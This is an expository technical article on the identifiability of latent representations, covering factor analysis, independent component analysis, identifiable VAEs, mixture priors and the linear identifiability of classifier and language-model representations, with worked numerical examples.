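# Identifiable latent representations, network weights and the recovery of interpretable features

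## Latent variables, generators and weights

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model uses to explain data. Many neural networks that generate images or model gene activity use latent variables, and researchers would like to interpret the learned values as, for example, the style of a picture or a biological process in a cell. This interpretation assumes that the data determine the values. A model is identifiable when unlimited data would determine them, either exactly or up to a known family of transformations. Statisticians have known since at least the 1950s that some linear models are not identifiable. The same problem arises in deep learning, where it affects what researchers can claim about the features inside a trained network.

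### The latent-variable model

A latent-variable model generates an observation x in steps. It draws a vector z of latent variables from a probability distribution, the prior. It passes z through a function f, the generator, and adds random noise ε:

x = f(z) + ε

*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives two examples. In one, x lists the activity of each gene in a cell and each coordinate of z stands for a biological process, so switching on a coordinate changes the activity of the genes associated with that process. In the other, x holds the pixels of an image and the coordinates of z stand for properties such as content and style.

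Interpretation goes the other way, from x back to z. This requires an inverse of f, which exists only if f never maps two different latent vectors to the same point. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, assume this, as does most of the literature. An input's representation is the vector that the model's inverse assigns to it. When there is noise, even someone who knows f exactly can recover only a probability distribution over the latent vectors that may have produced a given x, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) point out in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. Theoretical work mostly sets noise aside because, with additive noise of a suitable known kind, two models that give the noisy data the same distribution also give f(z) the same distribution.

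### Equal distributions, equal parameters

Write θ for everything that fitting has to determine, here the generator and the prior, and P(θ) for the distribution of data that follows from θ. On the classical definition, a model is identifiable if

P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) implies θ₁ = θ₂.

Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, different parameters give different distributions of tosses, so the model is identifiable. A computer program could instead simulate the coin by drawing a number z from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and outputting heads when z is above zero. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so this model is not identifiable. For example, the chance is about 69 per cent both when μ = 1 and σ = 2 and when μ = 10 and σ = 20, and we can't distinguish these settings however many tosses we observe.

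The tosses do determine the ratio, though. All the pairs (μ, σ) with the same ratio form an equivalence class, a set of parameter settings that produce the same data distribution. The model is identifiable up to that class, meaning that the data determine the class but not which of its members is correct. Every model is identifiable up to some class, so the phrase is informative only if the class is described (all rotations, for instance, or all reorderings). Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a model strongly identifiable when each class has a single member, but Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) use the same term in *ICE-BeeM*, a paper on a family of neural density models, for a result that holds only up to reordering, rescaling and shifting.

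The definition compares whole distributions, which amounts to assuming infinite data. With a finite sample, many parameter settings fit about equally well by chance, and more data will reduce their number. Identifiability concerns the ambiguity that remains once sampling error is gone, so a larger dataset or a better training algorithm cannot fix a failure of identifiability. The usual guarantee that estimates converge on the truth requires identifiability, but identifiability alone does not establish how much data is needed. Statisticians have worked out the sampling error in some detail for linear models, but for nonlinear models Hyvärinen and colleagues knew of nothing beyond simulations in 2023.

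### Factor analysis and its rotation

In factor analysis the generator is linear, x = Fz + ε, and the prior makes the coordinates of z independent Gaussians with variance 1. The entries of F are called loadings. In an invented example, a researcher measures two genes and fits two latent processes. In Fit A, gene 1's activity is 2z₁ plus noise and gene 2's is z₂ plus noise. Fit B comes from rotating the latent plane by 45 degrees, with new coordinates u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and changing the loadings to compensate.

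| | Fit A | Fit B |
|---|---|---|
| Gene 1, without noise | 2z₁ | 1.41u₁ + 1.41u₂ |
| Gene 2, without noise | z₂ | −0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂ |
| Variance of gene 1 | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Variance of gene 2 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Covariance of the genes | 0 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| Latent coordinates of a cell at (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely, so the two fits give the data the same distribution. They also have the same prior. Rotating a round Gaussian distribution leaves it unchanged, so u₁ and u₂ are again independent Gaussians with variance 1.

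Analysts commonly infer scientific groupings from the columns of F. They would conclude from Fit A that each process drives one gene, and from Fit B that one process raises both genes while another raises gene 1 and lowers gene 2. These are different biological conclusions, and data from more cells would not show which is right. Identifiability therefore matters to anyone who interprets a model, because if two equally good fits give different coordinates, a name attached to a coordinate may describe the fit rather than the data.

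Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees, because the covariance matrix of two variables has only three distinct numbers and F has four entries, which leaves the angle undetermined. With 20 observed and 20 latent variables, the data leave 190 numbers undetermined.

One remedy is to restrict the generator. An old convention, which Moran and Aragam trace to Anderson and Rubin (1956), lets gene 1 depend only on the first latent variable, gene 2 only on the first two, and so on, with fixed signs. No rotation preserves that pattern. In the example, this convention selects Fit A, and it would do so even if the processes in Fit B had produced the cells. Bing and colleagues (2020) use an assumption with more scientific content, that each latent variable has at least two observed variables that depend on it alone. Under some further conditions, their method finds those variables from the covariances.

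### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the linear generator but drops the Gaussian prior. Its basic form is x = Az, where A is an invertible square matrix, the latent variables z, or sources, are independent of one another, and there is no noise. A typical use is to recover two pieces of music from two recordings that each contain a different mixture of them.

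To see why the shape of the prior matters, let z₁ and z₂ be independent and uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, so that each has a variance of 1. Plotted against each other, they fill a square. Rotating them by 45 degrees stands the square on its corner. The covariances stay the same, but the new coordinates, u₁ and u₂, are not independent, because when u₁ reaches its largest value, 2.45, u₂ must be 0. The model requires independent sources, so it excludes this rotated solution, which factor analysis could not rule out.

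Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, makes the point quantitative with the excess kurtosis, a statistic built from fourth powers that equals zero for any Gaussian. For independent sources with variance 1, and weights with w₁² + w₂² = 1,

kurt(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂) = w₁⁴ kurt(z₁) + w₂⁴ kurt(z₂).

A uniform source has excess kurtosis −1.2, and an equal mixture of two such sources has −0.6. A Laplace source, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, has excess kurtosis 3, and an equal mixture of two has 1.5. In both cases the mixture is closer to Gaussian than its sources. Excess kurtosis is farthest from zero along the original axes, so an algorithm can search for them by maximizing its absolute value. With Gaussian sources it is zero in every direction, and the search cannot identify the axes.

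Sources with zero excess kurtosis can also be identifiable. For example, a source that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 has zero excess kurtosis but is not Gaussian, so Comon's general theorem (1994) covers it. Under that theorem, if at most one source is Gaussian and none is constant, any two solutions with independent sources differ only in the order, scale and shift of the sources. Setting all means to 0 and all variances to 1 leaves only order and sign undetermined. For two sources, that gives eight solutions, whereas factor analysis gives a continuum.

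For smooth densities Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof, which in two dimensions comes down to one line. Let h₁ and h₂ be the logarithms of the two source densities, and rotate the sources by an angle α. If the new coordinates are independent, their log density is a sum of a function of u₁ and a function of u₂, so its mixed second derivative must vanish everywhere. Up to sign, that derivative is

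cos α · sin α · (h₁″(z₁) − h₂″(z₂)).

Either α is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the axes or flips their signs, or h₁″ and h₂″ equal the same constant at every point. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so the density is Gaussian. This also shows why the theorem allows one Gaussian source, since any other rotation requires both sources to be Gaussian.

Latent variables can be rescaled in ICA but not in factor analysis, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy attribute the difference to the prior. Factor analysis fixes the prior variance of each latent variable at 1, which rescaling would change. ICA leaves the source distributions open, so doubling a source and halving its column of the mixing matrix A gives another valid solution. With unrestricted nonlinear generators, assuming independence leaves far more ambiguity than reordering and rescaling.

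### From the data to the generator to the weights

In deep learning, a neural network computes the generator f, and training produces a list of weights for that network. Recovering the weights from the distribution of the data therefore requires that the distribution determines f and that f determines the weights. Either condition can hold without the other.

In factor analysis, the generator function determines the weights, which are the entries of F and can be read off by feeding in (1, 0) and (0, 1). The data, however, determine the function only up to a rotation. The reverse holds in ICA when a network with two linear layers computes the mixing, so that x = W₂W₁z. The data determine the product W₂W₁ up to the order and scale of the sources, but the product does not determine W₁ and W₂. Doubling W₁ and halving W₂ leaves the product unchanged, as does applying any invertible matrix after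 W₁ and undoing it in W₂. The hidden layer's values W₁z can therefore change almost arbitrarily without changing the function. Nonlinear networks allow fewer such changes, but their hidden units can always be reordered.

Many settings of a network's weights map to the same function, so Khemakhem and colleagues define two settings as equivalent when their functions agree up to a stated transformation. They prove uniqueness for the functions, not for the individual weights. Practitioners often take features from intermediate layers, whose identifiability Hyvärinen and colleagues listed as a question for future research.

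### Features and directions

Interpretability researchers mostly study networks that were not designed as latent-variable models, especially language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. For each input x, a layer of such a network produces an activation vector h(x), a list of numbers with one entry per unit. These vectors lie in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in this space is a vector φ that gives each unit a fixed weight, and the projection φᵀh(x) measures how far the activation vector extends along that direction. A single unit corresponds to a direction along one axis.

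In the most common usage, a feature is a property of the input that the layer encodes along such a direction. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Adding the same vector to the embeddings of "king" and "man" gives points near "queen" and "woman" respectively, which suggests a direction for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, caution against generalising from this example because GloVe, a set of word embeddings, reportedly solved 75 per cent of such analogies on one test but under 30 per cent on a larger one.

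The linear representation hypothesis, as Elhage and colleagues (2022) word it, is that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. It appears to be false as a claim about all features, since Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation. How well a linear readout works also depends on which feature a researcher looks for. In a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear readouts distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99 per cent accuracy.

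Researchers disagree about what makes a direction a feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) holds that a direction gets its interpretation from training, which leads the model to use that direction in making predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as any subspace of a representation and treats its meaning as a separate empirical question. This definition has the advantage that researchers can call something a feature without assuming that it represents anything.

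Directions bring the ambiguity of factor analysis back inside the network. A common working assumption, spelled out in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), is that a layer's activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the input:

h(x) = s₁(x)φ₁ + s₂(x)φ₂ + …

This is the linear generator again, with the directions as the columns of F and the strengths as the latent variables. The same activation vectors may have more than one such decomposition. Comon's theorem applies if the strengths are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and there are as many features as dimensions. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) uses the theorem under these conditions to show that any linear transformation of the activations that yields independent outputs recovers the underlying concepts up to order and scale. But interpretability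 researchers often look for more features than a layer has units, in which case no invertible square matrix connects the features to the units.

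## How much of a latent representation the data can fix

Factor analysis leaves a rotation of the latent variables undetermined, while independent component analysis leaves only their order, scale and shift undetermined. Both results are cases of a theorem by Xi and Bloem-Reddy that also covers nonlinear generators. The theorem expresses a model's ambiguity in terms of the classes of generators and priors that its designer chooses.

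### The generator transform

Suppose two laboratories fit the same model to the same data. One obtains a generator f_a and a prior P_a, the other f_b and P_b. To convert a latent vector z from the first laboratory's coordinates to the second's, generate the observation f_a(z) and invert it with f_b:

g(z) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(z))

Xi and Bloem-Reddy call g the generator transform. Their Lemma 2.1 states that the two fits give the data the same distribution exactly when a vector drawn from P_a has distribution P_b after passing through g. In the noiseless case, if f_a(z_a) and f_b(z_b) have the same distribution, then applying f_b⁻¹ to both shows that g(z_a) and z_b do too. Applying f_b to g(z_a) and z_b proves the converse. Any change of coordinates that converts the first fit into the second equals g except on a set of probability zero.

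Theorem 2.2 follows from the lemma. Let A(F) be the set of all transforms that some pair of allowed generators produces, and let A(P) be the set of all invertible maps that carry one allowed prior to another, or to itself. The indeterminacy transformations of the model, the changes of latent coordinates that leave the data distribution unchanged, are the maps that belong to both sets:

A(F) ∩ A(P)

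The identity always belongs to both. If nothing else does, the model is strongly identifiable.

In factor analysis, A(F) consists of invertible matrices. A(P) contains every map that preserves the standard Gaussian. Many of these maps are nonlinear, and the only matrices among them are rotations and reflections. Independent component analysis has the same A(F), but its A(P) consists of the maps between distributions with independent, non-Gaussian coordinates. By Comon's theorem, the only matrices among these maps are those that reorder and rescale the coordinates.

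Theorem 2.2 shows that an identifiability result must come from shrinking A(F), A(P) or both. It does not specify what the two sets contain for a given model, and working that out is usually the hard part.

### A free nonlinear generator

The standard deep latent-variable model is the variational autoencoder (VAE). It has a generator network, a prior that is usually a standard Gaussian, and an encoder network that estimates which latent vectors could have produced a given x. If the generator can be any invertible function, A(F) contains every invertible map, and the ambiguity consists of all such maps that preserve the Gaussian.

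Some invertible maps that are much worse than rotations also leave the latent distribution unchanged. Suppose z has two latent variables and a standard Gaussian distribution, and we rotate each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance r from the origin, for example 90 degrees times r. In polar coordinates, the angle of z is uniform around the circle and independent of r. The map adds a fixed amount to the angle at each r, which keeps the angle uniform, so the distribution does not change. The map is invertible because r stays the same, so we can rotate each point back.

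| Point in the first fit | Rotation | Point in the second fit |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 45° | (0.35, 0.35) |
| (1, 0) | 90° | (0, 1) |
| (1.5, 0) | 135° | (−1.06, 1.06) |
| (2, 0) | 180° | (−2, 0) |

Suppose z₁ in the first fit is the size of an object in a picture. In the second fit, increasing the size moves the representation along a spiral, so both coordinates change and neither rises or falls steadily. The second generator undoes the spiral before it produces the picture, and the pictures have the same distribution as before. Any other dependence of the rotation angle on r would work, so the equally good fits form an infinite-dimensional family. In factor analysis with two latent variables, only one rotation angle and a possible reflection are left undetermined.

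Non-Gaussian sources do not help here as they do in the linear case. For example, two independent sources might be uniform between −1.73 and 1.73. We can convert each to a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert each coordinate back to a uniform one in the same way. The point (1, 0) becomes (0.80, 0) on the Gaussian scale, then (0.57, 0.57) after the rotation, and finally (0.74, 0.74). The new coordinates are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both sources. Unlike a plain 45-degree rotation, this map sends the square of possible values to itself.

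Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed that independence alone cannot identify the sources in nonlinear ICA, using constructions like an older one due to Darmois. For two continuous observed variables, x₁ and x₂, Darmois's construction replaces x₁ with its percentile, and x₂ with its percentile among observations with the same x₁. The two percentiles are independent and uniform whatever the distribution of x, so they qualify as a pair of sources, even though the first is just x₁ on a new scale.

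### The impossibility theorem and the training study

The result reached a wider audience through work on disentanglement, the attempt to learn representations in which a change in one underlying factor of the data changes a single coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version for any prior with a density and at least two independent coordinates. Infinitely many invertible maps preserve such a prior while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. So if a representation is perfectly disentangled for one generative model, another model produces the same data distribution from latent variables that are completely entangled with that representation, and observations of x alone cannot determine which model produced the data.

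The theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, but real images might have structure that a particular method happens to exploit. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged this, so they also ran a large experiment. They trained six variants of the VAE, each with a penalty or constraint meant to encourage disentanglement, on seven image data sets with known factors. For each variant and data set, they used six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds each, giving 12,600 models, which they scored on six measures of disentanglement.

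The random seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out good models without the true factors, even when they reused settings that had worked well on another data set. Most of the methods made the coordinates of latent vectors sampled from the encoder uncorrelated, but the coordinates of the encoder's mean vectors, which researchers normally use as the representation, remained correlated. The researchers also found no evidence that disentangled representations reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), added that the measures do not always agree on which representations are disentangled.

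We would expect results to vary across seeds if the representation is non-identifiable, but this variation isn't proof, since training runs can also end at different points because some fit less well. The study is best read as a test of whether the methods of 2017 and 2018 had useful preferences built in by accident, and apparently they did not. Later work has mostly added the missing structure on purpose.

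### Auxiliary variables

One approach is to observe an auxiliary variable u along with x, such as a class label or a time index. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, introduced the identifiable VAE, or iVAE, in which the prior depends on u. For example, u might be the tissue a cell comes from. The activity of biological processes would vary between tissues, while the generator, which describes how those processes affect the genes, would stay the same. Each value of u defines an environment.

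Two equally good fits must now agree in every environment, so a single transform g must map the first fit's prior to the second's in all of them. This excludes most of the maps above. For example, the spiral preserves a Gaussian centred on the origin but distorts one centred on (1, 0).

A short calculation shows how much ambiguity remains. Write p_a(z|u) and p_b(z|u) for the two fits' prior densities, and J(z) for the factor by which g stretches volume near z. Then

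p_a(z|u) = p_b(g(z)|u) · J(z).

The factor J(z) is the same in every environment. Dividing this equation by the one for a reference environment u₀ removes it:

p_a(z|u) / p_a(z|u₀) = p_b(g(z)|u) / p_b(g(z)|u₀)

The ratio of a point's probability densities in two environments therefore does not depend on the coordinates, so these ratios can serve as fixed references. The iVAE assumes priors from an exponential family, so the part of the log density that involves both z and u has the form η(u)·T(z). Here T(z) is a list of K functions of z, the sufficient statistics, and η(u) gives their weights in environment u. For Gaussian latent variables whose means and variances both vary across environments, T(z) contains every zᵢ and every zᵢ².

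After taking logarithms, each environment other than u₀ gives one linear equation relating T_a(z) to T_b(g(z)). Solving for K statistics takes K equations, hence K + 1 environments, and their weights must differ from those at u₀ in K linearly independent directions. The result is

T_b(g(z)) = L·T_a(z) + d,

where L is an invertible matrix and d is a constant vector. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that this follows from the form of the priors alone. The original proof assumed in addition that the latent variables are independent within each environment, which turns out to be unnecessary for this step.

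The equation constrains the coordinates differently depending on T. If only the means of Gaussian latent variables vary, T(z) is z, and the latent variables remain mixed by an unknown linear map. If the variances vary too, each new coordinate and its square must be sums of terms in zᵢ and zᵢ², with no products of different latent variables. If a coordinate contained a zᵢ² term, its square would contain a fourth power, and if it contained both z₁ and z₂, its square would contain a z₁z₂ term. Neither is allowed, so each new coordinate is a rescaled and shifted copy of a single old one. For ten latent variables, the linear guarantee requires 11 environments and the stronger one requires 21.

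Khemakhem and colleagues obtain a similar result for other exponential families with at least two statistics per latent variable, under additional smoothness conditions. Each learned variable then corresponds to one original variable, possibly through a nonlinear function.

These guarantees assume a perfect fit, which training a VAE may not produce. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the iVAE theory requires infinite data, an infinitely flexible generator, an encoder family that contains the true distribution of z given x and u, and an optimizer that finds the global maximum. In *Identifying Through Flows for Recovering Latent Representations*, Li, Hooi and Lee (2019) removed the condition on the encoder by using a normalizing flow, an invertible network with an exactly computable likelihood. They call their guarantee strong identifiability, but it leaves the same matrix L undetermined.

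The labels also have to fit the iVAE's assumption that the latent variables are independent once u is known. This is plausible when u influences the latent variables. If a person instead assigns the label after looking at the latent properties, knowing the label tends to make those properties dependent. For example, if the label is the sum of two properties, then once the sum is known, a high value of one implies a low value of the other. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) treat this case in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, assuming independent, non-Gaussian latent variables and as many prediction tasks as latent variables, with each target a linear combination of the latent variables plus noise. Under these assumptions, a network that predicts the targets optimally through a final linear layer must represent the latent variables up to an invertible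 matrix, and requiring independent coordinates reduces that matrix to reordering and rescaling. In practice, they train the network first and then apply linear ICA to its representation.

### Mixture priors

Identifiability does not always require an auxiliary variable. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that the prior is a mixture of Gaussians and that the generator is piecewise affine, meaning that it is a linear function plus a constant on each of several regions. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, compute such functions. Neither the number of Gaussians nor which one produced a given data point needs to be known.

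The proof uses the fact that a Gaussian mixture has an analytic density, so its values on any small region determine it everywhere. On some region of the data, both generators have affine inverses, so the map between their latent spaces is affine there. This map matches the two mixtures over a small region, so it must match them everywhere. The data therefore fix the prior up to an affine map, and also the generator if it is continuous and injective. The latent variables are fixed up to reordering, rescaling and shifting if they are independent within each Gaussian component and the ratio of variances between two of the components is different for each latent variable.

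A single Gaussian counts as a mixture, and in that case the theorem fixes the representation up to rotations and reflections. The spiral also preserves a Gaussian, but the theorem rules it out because it is not piecewise affine, so a ReLU network cannot undo it exactly. A large enough ReLU network can still approximate the spiral generator arbitrarily closely and give the data almost the same distribution. A finite sample may not be enough to distinguish the two distributions. Very different representations can therefore fit the data almost equally well even when the model is exactly identifiable, and Kivva and colleagues leave the question of how much data is needed to future work.

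Their experiments give some idea of how stable the representations are across training runs. They trained a VAE with a mixture prior ten times on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and compared the runs in pairs. The average correlation between latent coordinates was about 0.7 when they matched coordinates one to one, and 0.91 when they first allowed a linear map between the runs. This agrees fairly well with a guarantee that holds only up to a linear map. The correlations are evidence that the runs agree with one another, but we can't check whether the runs are right, because MNIST has no known latent variables to compare them with.

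The assumptions about the generator and the prior are both necessary. If the generator is unrestricted, almost any mixture can fit the same data, and if the prior is unrestricted, different piecewise affine generators can.

### Two routes to a unique representation

Like ICA, the iVAE cannot fix the scale of a latent variable, because it learns the priors along with the generator. Xi and Bloem-Reddy remove this ambiguity by freezing the priors in K + 1 environments before they fit the generator. Both fits then have the same T and the same weights η, and the ratio equations reduce to T(g(z)) = T(z). If T takes a different value at every z, as it does for Gaussians, g must be the identity, however flexible the generator is.

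Three environments with latent means (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough for two latent variables with variance 1 and a free nonlinear generator.

- With the first environment alone, g can be any map that preserves the standard Gaussian, including the spiral.
- The log ratio between the second environment and the first is z₁ − ½. Adding the second environment therefore fixes z₁, but g can still flip the sign of z₂.
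- The log ratio between the third and the first is z₂ − ½, so adding the third fixes z₂ as well.

If there were a third latent variable that no environment shifted, the data would not determine its sign. With two such variables, g could rotate them by an angle that depends on z₁.

Freezing the priors fixes how much they overlap, which may not match the data. An invertible generator cannot change how much two distributions overlap, so if the data from two tissues overlap less than their frozen priors, no such generator fits both. With enough data, a researcher could discover this. Xi and Bloem-Reddy suggest learning the priors for part of the training, then freezing them and publishing their values. This improves the fit, but another laboratory that learned its own priors might freeze different ones, so the representation is unique only among researchers who use the same published values.

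The other route restricts the generator and needs only one environment. A monotone triangular map has the form

x₁ = f₁(z₁), x₂ = f₂(z₁, z₂), x₃ = f₃(z₁, z₂, z₃), …

where each function increases in its last argument. The transform between two such generators is also monotone and triangular. If it preserves a frozen Gaussian prior, its first component is an increasing function that carries a standard Gaussian to itself, and the only such function is the identity. With z₁ fixed, the same reasoning applies to z₂, and so on. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that the model is strongly identifiable for any frozen prior whose density is positive everywhere, provided that there are as many latent as observed variables. If the model learns the priors but keeps the coordinates independent, each latent variable is fixed up to an increasing function of itself.

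Requiring the generator to be triangular generalizes the old convention in factor analysis that lets the first observed variable depend only on the first latent variable. Like that convention, it makes the result depend on the order in which the researcher lists the observed variables. Inverting a triangular generator amounts to Darmois's percentile construction, so z₁ is always x₁ on a new scale. Triangular maps can also turn any positive prior density into any positive data density, so such data cannot refute the restriction. Because uniqueness here comes from a convention, it does not show that the resulting variables mean anything.

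Researchers have proposed other restrictions on the generator, such as sparse dependence on the latent variables or limits on its matrix of derivatives. These restrictions rule out more of the generators that could have produced the data, but they may have more scientific content than an ordering.

### The classes in order

| Equally good fits may differ by | Effect on a coordinate | Example of a model |
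|---|---|---|
| Any map that preserves the prior | May depend on every latent variable, nonlinearly | Gaussian prior, free generator |
| An invertible linear map and a shift | May be a weighted sum of all latent variables | Mixture prior, ReLU generator |
| Reordering and a one-to-one function of each variable | Depends on one latent variable, on an unknown scale | Triangular generator, learned independent priors (order also fixed) |
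| Reordering, rescaling and shifts | Depends on one latent variable, with unknown units, sign and zero | Linear ICA |
| The identity only | Same number in every fit | Frozen priors in K + 1 environments |

The table is ordered from more ambiguity to less, but neither the linear class nor the component-wise class contains the other. Linear maps preserve straight lines but can mix the latent variables. Component-wise maps keep the variables separate but can stretch their scales unevenly, so that equal steps along a coordinate no longer represent equal changes in the variable. The maps in both classes are those that only reorder, rescale and shift the variables. Some uses tolerate a lot of mixing, so the class that is good enough depends on the use.

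### What the theorems assume

Theorem 2.2 requires every generator in the class to be injective, so that no two latent vectors give the same noiseless observation. Kivva and colleagues show how identifiability can fail without injectivity, using the generator f(z) = |z|. One prior is an equal mixture of three narrow Gaussians centred on −2, −1 and 3, and the other has centres at −2, 1 and 3. The absolute value maps −1 and 1 to the same value, so both models produce the same data distribution, but no affine map turns one prior into the other. Injectivity also fails for continuous generators with more latent than observed variables. If the generator ignores a latent variable, for instance, the data contain no information about it.

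All the generators must also have the same image, the set of points they can produce. If f_a(z) lies outside the image of f_b, no latent vector in the second fit produces that observation, so the transform g is undefined at z.

The observations need to be continuous, which rules out many applications to text, counts and yes-or-no answers. Suppose each observation is a single yes or no, with probability f(z) of yes. The data determine only the average of f(z), so a generator whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 produces the same half yes, half no data as one whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. More yes-or-no variables would narrow the possibilities, but any finite number of them has only finitely many outcome probabilities, which generally don't determine a distribution over continuous latent vectors. Khemakhem and colleagues added a correction about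 discrete data to the iVAE paper, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider identifiability highly unlikely in this setting unless the model is very restricted.

The theorems compare models within a chosen class, so they can show that a representation is the true one only if the class contains the process that produced the data. If two biological processes tend to rise and fall together, a model with independent latent variables cannot recover them as they are, though it may still converge on the same coordinates in every run. Kivva and colleagues note that their own assumptions describe the networks practitioners use and may not describe the world.

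## Classifiers and language models: final representations fixed up to a linear map

The theorems for generative models need continuous observations, which excludes most text. Classifiers and language models avoid this problem because they don't model how x arose, but compute a representation of x and use it to predict something else, such as the class of a picture or the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. If two such models make exactly the same predictions, and there are enough labels to predict, their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map. However, trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and even models whose predictions differ only a tiny amount can have very different representations.

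### The model and the proof

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models of the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible labels y′. Here f goes in the opposite direction from a generator: it takes an observation x to its final representation, a vector of M numbers. Each label y has an output vector g(y) of the same length, which researchers who work on language models call its unembedding. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the logit of y, and a label with a higher logit is more probable.

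In a classifier, the output vectors are the weights of the last layer. In the language model GPT-2, f is the network that takes the text so far as input, and g is a table with one vector per token. The formula also covers BERT, which predicts missing words, and some methods that learn from unlabelled images.

Now suppose that a second model, with f′ and g′, gives every label the same probability as the first for every input. Its network may have a different architecture, as long as M and the labels are the same. The proof begins with the ratio of the probabilities of two labels, y₁ and y₂. This ratio is the same in both models, and the sum in the denominator cancels:

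exp(f′(x)·g′(y₁)) / exp(f′(x)·g′(y₂)) = exp(f(x)·g(y₁)) / exp(f(x)·g(y₂))

Taking logarithms gives

(g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))·f′(x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x).

This is one linear equation for the M unknown entries of f′(x), so we need M of them. Choose M pairs of labels, and make the difference vectors from each model the columns of a matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations together say that

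L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).

If both matrices are invertible, then

f′(x) = A f(x), with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

The matrix A depends only on the output vectors, so the same A works for every input. If the representations f(x) span all M dimensions, substituting f′(x) = A f(x) into the equation for two labels shows that the differences between output vectors are multiplied by the inverse transpose of A.

The iVAE proof used log ratios in the same way, but between environments instead of labels.

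### An example with three classes

Take a two-dimensional representation and three classes with output vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For an input with f(x) = (2, 1), the logits are 0, 2 and 1. To get a second model, apply

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

to the representation, which gives (3, 1), and apply the inverse transpose of A, [[1, 0], [−1, 1]], to the output vectors.

| Class | Output vector, first model | Logit | Output vector, second model | Logit |
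|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, −1) | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Both models give the classes probabilities of 9, 67 and 24 per cent for this input. Their probabilities also agree on every other input, so no test of their predictions can distinguish them.

The coordinates have different meanings, though. In the first model, the first coordinate is the log odds of class 2 against class 1. In the second model, it is that quantity plus the log odds of class 3 against class 1. Angles change too. In the first model, the representations f(x) = (1, −2) and f(x′) = (2, 1) are at right angles. The second model represents the same two inputs as (−1, −2) and (3, 1), which are 135 degrees apart.

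### Too few labels

The proof requires M linearly independent difference vectors, a requirement Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. M + 1 labels give at most M independent differences, so a model needs at least M + 1 labels to satisfy the condition.

With only the first two classes of the example, there is one difference vector, (1, 0). The logits are 0 and the first coordinate of f(x), so the second coordinate never affects a prediction. One model could set it to zero, another to the brightness of the picture, and a third to the cube of the first coordinate. All three would predict equally well, and no invertible linear map connects their representations.

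Image classifiers often have fewer classes than final-layer units. If a network has ten classes and a final layer of 512 units, at most nine directions of that layer affect the class probabilities, and the remaining directions can vary without changing them. Language models usually have enough labels. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a representation of at most a few thousand dimensions. The difference vectors must still be linearly independent, and Roeder and colleagues argue that random initialization makes exact dependence extremely unlikely.

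If the condition fails, the free directions can matter when someone uses the representation for something other than next-token prediction. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) discusses models that take their own representations as input instead of the tokens they have produced. An optimal next-token predictor may behave arbitrarily in directions that its output layer ignores, so good next-token predictions do not guarantee that this feedback will work.

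### Biases and shifts

Many output layers also add a bias, a fixed number for each label, to the logits. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that if two language models with such output layers give identical outputs on every input, their final representations differ by an invertible linear map and a shift, whatever the models' architectures and weights. The shift is possible because the biases can cancel its effect on the logits. In the three-class example, adding (10, 0) to every representation raises the logit of class 2 by 10, and lowering the bias of class 2 by 10 cancels the change. The proof assumes that the representations span the whole space and that moving a representation in any direction affects the output.

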